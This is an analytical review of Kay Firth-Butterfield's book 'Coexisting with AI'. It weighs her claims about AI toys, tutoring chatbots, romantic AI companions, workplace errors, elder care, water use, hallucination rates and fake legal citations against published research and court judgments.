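# Kay Firth-Butterfield's "Coexisting with AI: Work, Love, and Play in a Changing World"

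## The book, its author and its reception

*Coexisting with AI: Work, Love, and Play in a Changing World* is a book about artificial intelligence for general readers. Its author, Kay Firth-Butterfield, is a British barrister who now advises large companies. She previously led work on AI at the World Economic Forum, which holds the annual Davos meeting of political and business leaders. She discusses AI's place in people's lives from infancy to old age, and argues that people should learn enough about it to use it "wisely", with humans in charge.

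Wiley published Firth-Butterfield's *Coexisting with AI* in January 2026 as a 256-page hardback. Booksellers list the hardback's release as 12 or 13 January, and the Kindle edition came out on 5 January. An older biography from Doughty Street Chambers, the London barristers' chambers where she is an associate, gives a different subtitle (*A Guide to living loving and working with AI*) and a planned date of November 2025. The delay may be why at least one catalogue dates the book to 2025.

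Just before publication, Firth-Butterfield told the technology journalist Jennifer Schenker, in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, that she wanted to write a simple introduction that staff, consumers and the general public could follow, because so many people are afraid of AI. She also wanted to widen the discussion from "people in the know in Davos" to everyone else, including the 2.6 billion people who, by her figure, have no internet access. An English-language hardback from a business publisher will reach few people in that last group. The realistic readership is closer to the one in the publisher's description, which runs from "tech executives to curious citizens", and Firth-Butterfield suggests that employers give the book to their staff.

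### The seven ages as a plan

The scheme comes from Shakespeare's *As You Like It*, where the melancholy courtier Jaques compares the world to a stage and divides a man's life into seven parts. These are the infant, the schoolboy, the lover, the soldier, the justice (a well-fed magistrate), the pantaloon (a thin old man in slippers) and a second childhood without teeth, sight or taste.

Firth-Butterfield begins with a long introduction, gives each age a chapter, and ends with two more chapters. The page counts below are calculated from her contents list.

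| Chapter | Pages | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The Ultimate Question of Life, the Universe, and Everything | 50 | What AI and chatbots are, and their dependence on data |
| 2. The Infant | 18 | AI and small children, including smart toys |
| 3. The Schoolboy | 16 | AI in education |
| 4. The Lover | 10 | AI companions: chatbots in the role of friend or romantic partner |
| 5. The Soldier | 14 | Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action |
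| 6. The Justice | 24 | Courts, surveillance and human rights |
| 7. The Pantaloon | 20 | AI in large and small businesses, and the legal consequences of using it badly |
| 8. Old Age | 4 | Healthcare, and care by robots |
| 9. The Future of Humanity (and AI) | 32 | Where AI may lead |
| 10. Conclusion | 2 | |

The subjects listed for chapters 2 to 8 come from Firth-Butterfield's own account in The Innovator. Those for chapters 1 and 9 are inferences from the chapter titles and the publisher's description of the book. The book has 190 pages of text, followed by ten pages on the Convention on the Rights of the Child, the United Nations treaty that took effect in 1990, and forty pages of notes, which is a lot for an introductory book of this length.

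Because the book is organized by areas of life, a parent with a talking toy in the house, or someone whose teenager has an AI girlfriend, can start from that situation without first learning how the software works. This structure also keeps the book from being only about jobs. A book organized by technology could explain each kind of system once and properly, but it would probably date faster, and few parents know in advance whether their worry is about speech recognition or language models.

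Arranging the book by areas of life has larger drawbacks than first appear, because it scatters problems that affect several areas. False statements by chatbots matter to pupils, judges, companies and patients, and surveillance concerns both children with connected toys and defendants in court. Organising the book by risk would bring these discussions together and require some ranking of the risks. The book gives slightly more space to smart toys and small children than to autonomous weapons, though this presumably doesn't reflect a judgement about which is more serious. Most readers will also never be soldiers or judges. Those two chapters cover institutions that act on readers, and advice about using AI well is of limited help to people affected by someone else's use of it.

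Shakespeare's ages also leave out most of ordinary working life. Firth-Butterfield addresses this by using the pantaloon for a chapter on business, which fits better than it may seem to, because the original Pantalone of Italian comedy was a Venetian merchant. The book gives four pages to old age, when people may depend most on others' decisions about machines. The ages organise only a little over half of the text, and the introduction and the chapter on the future together take up 82 pages.

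### The argument and "wise use"

Firth-Butterfield starts from the claim that AI is a tool, which people can use for good or ill. In CEO Monthly's *Coexisting With AI*, an interview from the same month, she adds that people with good intentions can also use it badly if they do not understand it. Her example is a doctor who lets AI take notes, does not check them, and makes a wrong diagnosis.

Firth-Butterfield told CEO Monthly that people across the Global North are turning against AI because they expect it to take their jobs, spread misinformation and reduce human contact. She grants that people are already using AI in these ways. But she argues that a public without confidence in AI will lose its benefits, so she wants employees, customers and citizens to understand it well enough to help decide what it is for. In The Innovator she points out that these are the same people, which means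 a company that trains its staff is also training other companies' customers.

Whether understanding AI makes people more confident in using it is open to question. Someone who learns how often a chatbot invents things may sensibly use it less. Firth-Butterfield could accept that, since using a tool wisely includes knowing when not to use it, but an executive who buys the book to increase the use of AI might be disappointed. When chief executives ask her why staff are not using AI, she tells them that employees trust neither the technology nor the employer's intention to keep them on. A book can help with distrust of the technology, but only the employer can address the fear of losing jobs.

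The word "tool" also fits the note-taking program better than it fits an AI agent, which takes actions such as sending messages or changing records. Firth-Butterfield worries about agents because many companies let departments create their own, and without proper limits these can "create havoc really quickly". She argues that humans should be in charge of the machine. Companies would need to build and supervise agents that way even if nobody called them tools.

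Firth-Butterfield is also not entirely settled on how much choice is left. Salmon (2026) reports in *New book urges leaders to put AI accountability first*, an article for the trade site IT Brief UK, that she warns against treating adoption as inevitable. Yet when Pozniak asked her in 2024, in *What should students, parents and teachers know about AI*, whether AI in education was inevitable, she said yes, and that "you can't step back from it now". The two positions are compatible if AI's arrival is certain and only the terms are open, which seems to be her view.

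Firth-Butterfield told CEO Monthly that "wise use" is her name for using AI responsibly, which means knowing what a tool does well and badly and setting limits to fit. The limits depend on the job. An autonomous weapon has to be highly reliable and must not be used domestically, while a business needs staff who know how often a model makes mistakes and how to catch them. She prefers "wise" to "responsible" or "ethical" because most people do not want a lecture on ethics, even if they think they do. She says companies become very willing to adopt guardrails when told that these will save them the cost of later problems.

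An appeal to savings is probably a good way to get a board's attention, but it only works where careless users suffer the consequences themselves, as a law firm does when it files an invented precedent. When the harm falls on others, self-interest gives users much less reason to be careful. Firth-Butterfield faces this problem when she discusses the environment. She told The Innovator that European companies leave AI's environmental impact to the firm that supplies the model. She rejects that excuse on the ethical ground that everyone who uses the tool bears responsibility for it. "Wise" therefore has to cover duty as well as self-interest, because some of her advice depends on duty.

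Firth-Butterfield's business examples mostly concern generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video in response to a request. Few companies make such systems from scratch. Most build their products on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model such as those behind ChatGPT. They then take on the risk of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, such as an invented court case. She particularly fears that these statements will get into a company's own records, where later work will build on them.

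CEO Monthly defines hallucinations as "errors", which is too broad. A program that mistranscribes a word or ranks job applicants unfairly has made an error without inventing anything, so a hallucination rate is not an overall error rate. Firth-Butterfield tends to bring up deepfaked documents alongside hallucinations, but they are a separate problem. A person forges a medical report on purpose, and learning to check a chatbot's citations does not teach an employee to spot the forgery.

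### The author and her interests

Firth-Butterfield began her career as a barrister in England, in family law according to the Financial Remedies Journal's profile, *Kay Firth-Butterfield*, and was a judge for a time. She then moved to Texas and taught at St. Edward's University. The Daily Texan's *UT senior research fellow awarded TIME100 Impact Award* (2024) suggests that she was teaching there in 2011 when a *TIME* article on the "singularity", a hypothetical future of runaway technological growth, drew her to AI. *People planet the golden thread for AI governance pioneer Kay Firth-Butterfield*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, repeats a forecast that caught her attention, that by 2045 there would be about a billion times as much artificial intelligence as human intelligence. She began to wonder what living with such machines would be like, which is roughly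 the subject of the book.

She was then working on human rights and human trafficking. She told ATX Woman that she was writing a human rights book with a chapter on people and AI when she met the chief executive of Lucid AI, an Austin startup, on a plane. He ended up offering her a job. She became the company's chief AI ethics officer in 2014. Most of her biographies describe her as the world's first, while the IAPP more carefully calls her the "first-known". She later headed AI at the World Economic Forum until 2023, and her projects there included the Smart Toy Awards.

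Firth-Butterfield's career helps explain much of the book's structure. The chapter on infants draws on her work on toys. The longest of the seven life-stage chapters is on justice, and she also served on the Lord Chief Justice's advisory panel on AI and law, according to New America's *Kay Firth-Butterfield*. The publisher's description names human trafficking as one of two problems that AI might help solve.

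Since leaving the Forum she has run Good Tech Advisory. Infoshare's *Kay Firth-Butterfield*, a speaker page for a technology conference, describes the firm as offering companies "thought leadership, advice and support" on AI. She told The Innovator that she advises Fortune 500 companies. She also gives paid talks. Executive Speakers' *Kay Firth-Butterfield* lists a fee of $20,000 to $30,000, announces the book near the top, and offers a keynote called "How to Wisely Transform your Business with AI".

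This gives her a commercial interest in one of her main recommendations. She says in The Innovator that the best way to avoid AI's problems at work is to train all employees, and that companies are making a mistake when they let staff train themselves, because the staff "don't know what they don't know". She may well be right, but an adviser to companies would be expected to say this, and the case for corporate training needs support from people who don't earn their living from it.

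### Reception

Nearly everything that appeared about the book around its publication is publicity, or close to it. The Innovator's interview is the most substantial piece. Schenker asks about subjects from jobs to the environment but does not challenge the answers. The questions in CEO Monthly came from a speakers' bureau, and Champions Speakers Agency's *Kay Firth-Butterfield* invites readers to hire her through the same bureau. Salmon's news report of 23 January picks out a real theme, that companies must settle who answers for a decision when a system fails, but it quotes only the author and does not judge the book.

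New America's *Co-Existing with AI* announced a book talk at the Washington think tank where Firth-Butterfield is a fellow, with the head of her own programme as moderator. She gave evidence to a committee of the UK Parliament on 14 January 2026, and a week later she attended a round table hosted by *TIME* in Davos. According to Digital Watch's *Davos roundtable calls for responsible AI growth*, she argued there that wider AI literacy, with input from workers and parents, should underpin future certification of AI tools. AI literacy here means understanding AI well enough to judge when to use it and when to doubt it. The Digital Watch report does not mention the book. These invitations are evidence of her considerable standing in the field, but offer little evidence of the book's accuracy.

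Booksellers' pages carry the publisher's description but no endorsements from other writers or experts. No newspaper, trade journal or academic journal seems to have reviewed the book independently. Most books go unreviewed, so this does not count against it, although Kirkus Reviews (2025) praised a similar book, a guide to AI by the journalist Christopher Mims, three months before its publication. That book also came out in January 2026 and has the same length, 256 pages. Firth-Butterfield's book is also missing from the sixteen titles in the *Responsible Tech Summer Reading List 2026* (2026) by All Tech Is Human, a non-profit whose interests are very close to hers. The organisation takes nominations from the public, so the omission may only mean that nobody nominated the book.

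Firth-Butterfield's book has drawn little public response from ordinary readers. In March 2026 it had two ratings on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books, one of five stars and one of three. The only reviewer to leave a written comment, in late February, said the book prompts thought about what people stand to gain and lose from AI, and would recommend it "to my students and to my parents".

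## What surveys and experiments show about children, relationships, work and care

Firth-Butterfield's advice about children, partners, jobs and old age depends partly on claims about how AI affects people, and researchers have begun to test some of them. She makes most of these claims in her interview with The Innovator. Others come from the Joint Committee on Human Rights' uncorrected transcript of its January 2026 hearing, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*. The evidence is strongest on schoolwork and weakest on the care of old people.

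### Talking toys

Firth-Butterfield told The Innovator that the chapter on infancy is about how to use AI wisely with small children. The newest toys contain generative AI, so a child can have an unscripted conversation with a stuffed animal.

Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson of the University of Cambridge spent a year studying how children up to the age of five respond to such toys. CHIA, the Cambridge centre that Gibson co-directs, announced their findings in March in *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026). The researchers filmed 14 children at London children's centres, each playing for the first time with Gabbo, a soft toy made by Curio Interactive, then interviewed each child and a parent. They also surveyed early-years educators, and held focus groups and workshops with practitioners and 19 leaders of children's charities.

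The toy often misunderstood the children, according to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*. When a three-year-old told it "I'm sad", it replied that it was a happy little bot and wanted to keep the fun going. When a five-year-old said "I love you", it answered with a reminder to keep to "the guidelines provided". It mistook parents' voices for the child's. During pretend play, it turned down an imaginary present because it couldn't open it. Goodacre worries that children may confide in a toy instead of an adult and get comfort from neither.

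The study observed fourteen children, enough to show that a toy on sale makes these mistakes but too few to estimate how often such toys make them. Several children hugged and kissed Gabbo, but children do that to ordinary teddy bears too, and Goodacre says it may only reflect vivid imaginations. Because the toy was new to every child, the researchers could not see whether the affection lasted, or whether months of use would change how a child talks or plays. Most of the parents and educators thought AI toys could help children's communication skills, but the study did not measure this.

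In *AI and toddlers* (2026), a podcast from the Washington think tank Brookings, the psychologist Kathy Hirsh-Pasek says there is "virtually no data" on AI's impact on young children. She thinks toys designed to teach have real potential, though when she and her colleagues checked the 100 most downloaded apps in 2021, only three met their criteria for an educational app. She would keep young children away altogether from toys that act as companions, some of which protest when the child has to leave. Her colleague Sweta Shah adds that, unlike real playmates, these toys never quarrel, and children need practice at quarrelling.

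Firth-Butterfield's wording implies that AI can be used wisely with small children. Hirsh-Pasek advises against using AI companion toys, while the Cambridge researchers advise parents to play alongside the child and keep the toy in a shared room. The evidence supports caution but doesn't yet show who is right.

Gibson told the design magazine Dezeen that toy designers should consider children's rights as well as what suits an age group. The Convention on the Rights of the Child, which Firth-Butterfield prints as an appendix, lists those rights, including privacy and play, and obliges governments to make children's best interests a primary consideration. Parents and lawmakers can judge a toy by this standard, though the 1990 treaty does not specifically cover toys that converse with children.

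### Learning with a chatbot

Firth-Butterfield writes in The Innovator that studies show AI can harm people's ability to learn and think critically, but that, used wisely, it can also open education to those who otherwise lack the chance. At the January 2026 hearing she described the harm more strongly, saying that pupils who use too much AI will not learn things and that there is now science to support this.

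*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it in 2025. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Students in about fifty classrooms had four 90-minute maths sessions, covering about 15% of the term's curriculum. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third used GPT Tutor, which gave hints but not the answer. The researchers then tested all the students without the chatbots.

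| Group | Practice problems | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | Baseline | Baseline |
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | About the same |

The 17% is a relative fall. If the textbook group had averaged 60 marks out of 100, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50. Because students were assigned at random, the groups should have been alike at the start, whereas in ordinary school life the students who rely most on a chatbot may be the ones who were already struggling. The researchers attribute the fall to students using the plain chatbot as a "crutch" and so doing less of the thinking themselves.

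The guided tutor more than doubled students' practice scores. On the later test, however, its users only matched the students who had worked alone, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Guidance largely removed the harm, but over four sessions students learned no more maths with the tutor than with a textbook.

Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, which is now an old model. A better one might give better hints, but it would also give students more reliable answers to copy, so there is no obvious reason to think the problem has gone away. The trial is also a limited test of what Firth-Butterfield says. It measured maths grades, which are not the same as critical thinking. Her warning at the hearing was about using *too much*, but the trial compared two designs, and no group was given less of the same chatbot.

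More recent work suggests the same. According to FutureEd, an education think tank, one researcher on the June 2026 working paper *Faster Completion, Less Learning* fears that "cognitive surrender" may extend from maths to writing and science. FutureEd adds that the paper does not establish how much harm AI is doing or how many students it affects.

None of this tests the claim about access. The Turkish students already had a school, a teacher and a textbook. For someone with none of these, even GPT Base might be better than nothing. But a person without a teacher will probably use an ordinary free chatbot, the kind that did the damage in Turkey, and will have nobody to notice any harm. The claim is plausible but needs its own trial, preferably among people who are out of school.

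### AI partners and loneliness

Firth-Butterfield told The Innovator, without naming a source, that "some 20%" of American men have an AI intimate partner. The closest match is a survey in the Institute for Family Studies' *Counterfeit Connections*. Researchers linked to Brigham Young University questioned nearly 3,000 American adults, and 19% reported having chatted with an AI system meant to simulate a romantic partner.

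The 19% figure covers women as well as men and counts anyone who has ever tried such a chatbot. It therefore includes men who spent ten minutes with an AI girlfriend out of curiosity as well as men who talk to one every night. Users spend an average of only about 50 minutes a week with these chatbots, according to PsyPost's *Romantic AI use is surprisingly common and linked to poorer mental health*.

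The 19% also looks too high for American adults as a whole. Among people aged 18 to 30, 31% of men and 23% of women had chatted with a romantic AI, compared with 15% of men and 10% of women among older people. To get 19% overall, young adults would have to make up almost half the sample, but they are only about a fifth of the adult population. The researchers recruited 1,000 extra young adults, which probably explains the high figure. Adjusting roughly for age lowers the total to 15 or 16%, and the figure for men to about 18%. So "some 20%" is a fair estimate of the share of men who have tried a romantic chatbot, but a poor estimate of the share who have an AI partner.

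*Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up published a year later by several of the same researchers, restates their earlier result as one in five adults "using" an AI romantic companion. It is easy to see how "using" a companion then became *having* one.

In the follow-up, the researchers at least asked about regular use. They surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30, according to the Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* page, and reported on those who were dating, engaged or married. In another survey, Vantage Point Dallas Counseling's *Artificial Romance*, a therapy practice asked about every kind of relationship with AI, while The Independent's *Nearly a third of Americans have had a 'romantic relationship'* focused on romantic ones. O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI as a secret confidant*, reports a Pew Research Center survey on the broader question of what people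 use chatbots for.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies | US adults | Ever having chatted with a simulated romantic partner | 19% |
| Willoughby and colleagues | Americans aged 18 to 30 in a relationship | Regularly interacting with one | 15% |
| Gallup, cited by Willoughby and colleagues | Americans aged 18 to 28 | Using a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month | 10% |
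| Vantage Point Dallas Counseling | US adults | An "intimate or romantic relationship" with a chatbot | 28% |
| Pew, reported by O'Sullivan | US adults | Using chatbots for company | 4% |

The counselling practice's question is closest to Firth-Butterfield's claim, and its figure of 28% of adults is higher than hers. But it is hard to believe that so many have had a romantic relationship with a chatbot when only 4% use one for company. Some may have tried it and stopped, and some may define "relationship" very loosely. The questions about regular or recent use are more informative, and they suggest a figure of about 10 to 15% among *young* adults. The share among men of all ages is probably lower.

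Firth-Butterfield finds it unsurprising that lonely young people cling to AI partners, and she warns that doing so may isolate them further. The largest recent survey on this, Gallup's from November 2026, covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion, and that those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Around 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so young people who have an AI companion rarely have nobody else.

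The link with loneliness could arise in several ways. Lonely people may turn to chatbots because they have few friends to talk to, or time with a chatbot may reduce time with friends. Something else, such as moving to a new town, may also both make people lonely and leave them with empty evenings. A survey that asks everyone once would find the same pattern in each case, and Gallup's researchers say they cannot distinguish between these explanations using theirs. Doing so would take an experiment like the one in Turkey, in which researchers gave a companion chatbot to some people at random, kept others off it, and measured loneliness before and after.

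*Counterfeit Connections* is less careful. Over half the men in its survey who used AI for sexual or romantic purposes reported high levels of loneliness, almost double the rate among other men, and the report predicts that further research will show the apps deepen isolation. A heading in the follow-up says that secret AI partners "decrease the stability of real-life relationships", but the text below it concedes that the direction of cause and effect is unclear. One of its two publishers, the Institute for Family Studies, exists to strengthen marriage and family life, which may explain the heading but doesn't make the figures wrong. The Dallas practice found that people who said their relationships were successful were *more* likely to explore intimacy with AI, which fits badly with the loneliness explanation.

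Firth-Butterfield also said at the hearing that Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, and Google had just settled a lawsuit out of court with the parent of a teenager who "apparently killed himself because of a relationship with a chatbot". She was right to say "apparently", because the settlement ended the case without a court deciding what caused the death. The case is a serious reason to examine how these products respond to users in distress. It is not evidence of how often such deaths happen, because that would require knowing how many teenagers use the chatbots and how many of them would have been in danger anyway.

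### Trust and "work slop"

Firth-Butterfield says staff avoid AI because they trust neither the tool nor their employer. Her account comes from conversations with chief executives, who can speak reliably about their own frustration but are describing other people's behaviour, and the motive is her interpretation. Staff might also avoid AI because it doesn't suit their work, or because nobody has given them time to learn it. A survey of non-users could compare these reasons, but as with the loneliness surveys, it would be hard to tell cause from effect, since distrust might be a result of never having used the tool.

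At the hearing, Firth-Butterfield described "work slop", her term for bad AI-assisted work that a colleague has to fix. Citing the *Harvard Business Review*, she said fixing it takes up to two hours. Baroness Kennedy, a committee member, gave the more serious example of a police chief who made a decision after receiving information about a football match that did not exist. Firth-Butterfield answered that everybody needs training to doubt chatbots' answers.

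The same company may employ some people who don't use AI because they distrust it and others who trust it so much that they don't check its output. A campaign to build confidence in AI would help with the first problem, but it would make the overtrust worse.

The two-hour figure alone doesn't show whether a company loses time by using AI. A manager would also need to know whether two hours is typical or a worst case, and how often documents need repair. Suppose AI saves half an hour on each of ten documents. If one of them needs two hours of repair, the company still saves three hours overall, but if three do, it loses an hour.

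Schools provide some evidence that careless use of AI at work can affect other people. FutureEd describes an experiment by Alp Sungu, one of the researchers behind the Turkish maths trial, and colleagues including the psychologist Angela Duckworth. They followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students in a chain of private schools in Turkey in spring 2025. Their draft paper is titled *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, and Sungu thinks one possible explanation is that teachers are letting AI produce homework and lesson plans with very little input of their own. That would be close to work slop, except that students can't send it back. Teaching differs from most office work, but an experiment that follows the people on the receiving end is better evidence than an executive's impression.

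### Doctors' notes and robot carers

Firth-Butterfield's chapter on old age covers care by robots. She told the hearing that as the working population shrinks, people will need to rely more on AI in elder care, which makes it more urgent to get human oversight right. This forecast is reasonable. A shortage of carers makes robots more likely to be used, but it doesn't mean they will provide good care.

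"Care" also covers very different tasks. A robot that lifts someone safely out of bed may be useless as company, and one that converses well may not detect that its owner has stopped eating. Trials would have to test these abilities separately and compare the robot with the help people would otherwise get, since a robot that is worse than an attentive nurse may still be much better than no help.

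Gabbo's problems in conversation with young children could recur in robots that care for old people. Adults generally speak more clearly than three-year-olds, but a stroke or dementia can make speech hard to follow, and a cheerful reply to "I'm sad" would be just as inappropriate for an old person. In the Brookings podcast, Hirsh-Pasek describes autistic children who grew attached to a robot called Moxie and lost it after it went off the market. Old people who depend on a robot would run the same risk, and some would lose practical help as well as company.

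AI-written medical notes are a more immediate issue. Firth-Butterfield told the committee that when her own doctor asked to record a consultation, she agreed on condition that the doctor would read the notes if an AI system was involved. She has the same fear for NHS records as for companies' own records. An error could spread if, for example, a program recorded the wrong allergy, a referral letter repeated it, and the next doctor took one record as confirmation of the other.

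To measure how often this happens, researchers would need to compare the notes with recordings of the consultations and count the errors that remain after the doctor has checked, since those reach the record. They would also need to count the errors in notes that doctors write themselves, as a baseline. Omissions deserve particular attention because a doctor may well spot an invented symptom, but a missing one leaves nothing on the page to look wrong. Asking the doctor to check is sensible advice and free for the patient, but checking takes the doctor time, and saving time is a large part of the reason for using the software.

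## What measurements, court cases and law show about errors, water, war and democracy

In interviews about the book, Firth-Butterfield repeatedly says that every prompt uses about a quarter of a litre of water and that AI hallucinates up to 60% of the time. She gives no source for either figure. Both are badly wrong as general statements, though each resembles a real measurement.

### A quarter of a litre per prompt

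Firth-Butterfield told The Innovator that "we know" the water figure. In CEO Monthly, she says she hopes the book will make readers ask whether each query is worth that much water.

Chatbots use water mainly at data centres, many of which evaporate it to cool their servers, and at the power stations that supply them, which evaporate more. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) estimated both uses for GPT-3, a predecessor of the first ChatGPT model, in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*. They assumed that a medium-sized request took 0.004 kilowatt-hours of electricity, then multiplied this by the water that Microsoft's data centres and the local power stations consume per kilowatt-hour. The American average was 16.9 millilitres per request, most of it at the power station. Depending on the site, a 500 ml bottle of water was enough for roughly 10 to 50 responses, a comparison that *The Fallacy of Sustainable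 Generative AI* (2026) still repeats.

Google has since published measurements from its own servers in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, or about 0.22 without the building's overheads. Google's data centres consume 1.15 millilitres of water per watt-hour, which at the lower energy figure gives about a quarter of a millilitre per prompt. The published figure is 0.26 millilitres, or five drops. Firth-Butterfield's number is almost exactly a thousand times larger, which suggests that somebody mistook millilitres for litres, although only she could confirm it.

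| Estimate | One prompt | Ten prompts a day | A year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firth-Butterfield | 250 ml | 2.5 litres | About 910 litres |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-3, US average | 16.9 ml | 169 ml | About 62 litres |
| Elsworth and colleagues, cooling water only | 0.26 ml | 2.6 ml | Just under 1 litre |
| The same Gemini prompt with power-station water added | About 1 ml | About 10 ml | About 3.7 litres |

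The last row is calculated from the two papers because Google's figure leaves out a lot. *Expert Assessment* (2025) points out that the figure counts only the water that cools the data centre. At the American average of 3.14 litres per kilowatt-hour, power stations add about three-quarters of a millilitre. Google also leaves out training the model, outside networks and the user's own device. Its figure is a median for text prompts, so it doesn't show the small share of requests that use far more energy than the rest.

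A GPT-3 request does come close to a quarter of a litre if all the water withdrawn is counted, at about 0.2 litres on Li and colleagues' assumptions. But American power stations consume only about three of the 44 or so litres they withdraw per kilowatt-hour, and return the rest to the river or lake. Over 90% of the 0.2 litres is likewise returned, so most readers would hardly consider it "used".

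A demanding enough prompt could also use far more water than a typical one. *Quantum Combinatorial Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that a long prompt to o3, an OpenAI model that works through problems at length, uses over 33 watt-hours. That implies about 140 millilitres of water at average American rates, and nearly 400 in Washington state, where reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams lose a lot of water to evaporation. In 2024 *The Washington Post*, working with one of Li's co-authors, estimated that GPT-4 used half a litre to write a 100-word email. That estimate assumed 140 watt-hours, nearly 600 times what Google measured for its median prompt.

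Unusually heavy work could use a quarter of a litre of water, and an AI agent that runs for hours may well use more. But the figure is wrong for "every prompt", and most wrong for Firth-Butterfield's example of a teenager asking what to wear to school.

None of this settles the dispute over new data centres in South Carolina, her other example. People who live near a data centre care how much water it takes from the local supply, and five drops multiplied by billions of prompts can be a lot in a dry place. The location and design of the building matter more than the question typed. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes AI research at a data centre that evaporated no water on site, and notes that another centre could do the same work with a very different footprint. It recommends regulating cooling systems and power supply. Firth-Butterfield instead asks users to ration their queries,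 which puts the burden on the people with the least control over the result.

### "Up to 60%"

Firth-Butterfield told The Innovator that generative AI is "hallucinating up to 60% of the time". At the hearing, she said that foundation models' hallucinations "do not get less", however good the models get.

The figure probably comes from *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a test of eight AI search tools that Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism published in CJR in March 2025. The researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of twenty publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly.

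That figure combined the results for all the tools. The best, Perplexity, was wrong on 37% of queries and the worst, Grok 3, on 94%, so "up to" presents an average as a maximum. The task was also narrow, as finding the source of a quotation is not much like summarising a contract or drafting an email. The failures are still embarrassing, because the researchers chose excerpts that an ordinary Google search would trace within its first three results. They caution against extrapolating the findings to all models. Not every wrong answer was a hallucination, since a tool can credit an excerpt to the wrong real newspaper without inventing anything. But 154 of Grok 3's 200 links led to error pages, so there was plenty of invention too.

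Her claim that models don't improve had some support in the spring of 2025. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) describes an argument over a *New York Times* report that hallucination rates were rising as models became more capable. Even a critic of that report expected models such as o3 to hallucinate more, because they make more attempts at an answer. By January 2026 the claim was out of date. According to *New sources of inaccuracy*, OpenAI said in August 2025 that GPT-5 was significantly less likely to hallucinate than its predecessors, though it remained uneven across tasks. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reports that the share of chatbot answers about the news with significant problems fell from 51% in a BBC study in February 2025 to 37% in a European Broadcasting Union study that October. The two studies asked different questions, so the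 fall only suggests improvement. A test in October 2026 found 14% of answers about voting information wrong or outdated, but it also measured a different task.

Hallucinations have not disappeared. In mid-2026, freeCodeCamp's *That's embarrassing* (2026) was still explaining why the best models hallucinate. If Firth-Butterfield had said that companies should not wait for the problem to vanish, the evidence would have supported her.

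A single error rate would mislead even if it were current, because it depends on how often a tool declines to answer. A chatbot that answers all of 100 questions and gets 40 wrong has an error rate of 40%. One that answers only 50 of them and gets 10 wrong has an error rate of 10% of the questions or 20% of its answers, but it leaves half the questions unanswered. Similarly, the Tow Center found that paid versions of the tools gave both more correct answers and more wrong ones than the free versions, because they rarely declined.

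The exaggeration could also lead employees to stop checking. An employee who expects errors in 60% of answers but finds only one in the first thirty may conclude that the warnings were nonsense. A company would do better to test its own tools on its own work and tell staff the result.

### Invented cases and an invented football match

Firth-Butterfield is more reliable on the courts, her own field. She told The Innovator that English lawyers who file hallucinated material can go to prison, lose their licence or pay a fine, and that this is "equally applicable to the head of chambers or the head of the law firm". At the hearing she credited "the President" with trying to stop the problem "with Elandi". The transcript is uncorrected, and she almost certainly said *Ayinde*, which the President of the King's Bench Division decided in June 2025.

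Frederick Ayinde brought a housing claim against the London Borough of Haringey. His barrister's written argument cited five cases that did not exist, which the council's lawyers noticed when they could not find them. Ritchie (2025), in *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey*, ordered the barrister and the law centre that had instructed her to pay £2,000 each towards the council's wasted costs. Regan (2025), in *The insider*, wrote that there was still no accepted explanation of where the cases came from, although most people suspected AI.

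Two senior judges then considered the matter together with a claim against a Qatari bank, in which a solicitor had relied on legal research his client had done with AI. Eighteen of the 45 authorities cited in that claim were fictitious. In the High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), the judges said that in such cases a court can rebuke lawyers publicly, make them pay costs, strike out the claim, refer them to their regulator, start contempt proceedings or call in the police. Contempt can lead to a fine or prison. Deliberately putting false material before a court to interfere with justice is a crime with a maximum sentence of life in prison.

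Firth-Butterfield's list of penalties is therefore roughly right, but the penalties don't all follow from the same conduct. Lawyers risk prison if they knowingly mislead the court or don't care whether they do, while careless lawyers are more likely to be ordered to pay costs and referred to their regulator. The court cannot take away a barrister's right to practise in a case like this, because a disciplinary tribunal decides that. In *Ayinde*, the judges thought the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but chose not to start them, partly because she was so junior. They referred the lawyers to their regulators.

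Her remark in the interview about heads of chambers goes too far, because it gives the impression that the judges said one barrister's false citation exposes the head of chambers to the same penalties. They did not say that. The judgment requires people in charge, including heads of chambers and managing partners, to take practical and effective measures so that everyone who works under them understands the duty to check. Courts will ask in future cases whether they have done so, and a head of chambers who ignored this responsibility could expect trouble.

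She also fears that hallucinations will become precedent. An invented case in a barrister's argument binds nobody unless it gets past the other side and the judge and into a judgment. In *Ayinde*, it did not get past the other side. The danger is greater where one side has no lawyer, or where both sides use the same tool and neither checks. Her colleagues complain of a more common problem, which is that they have to look up everything their opponents cite.

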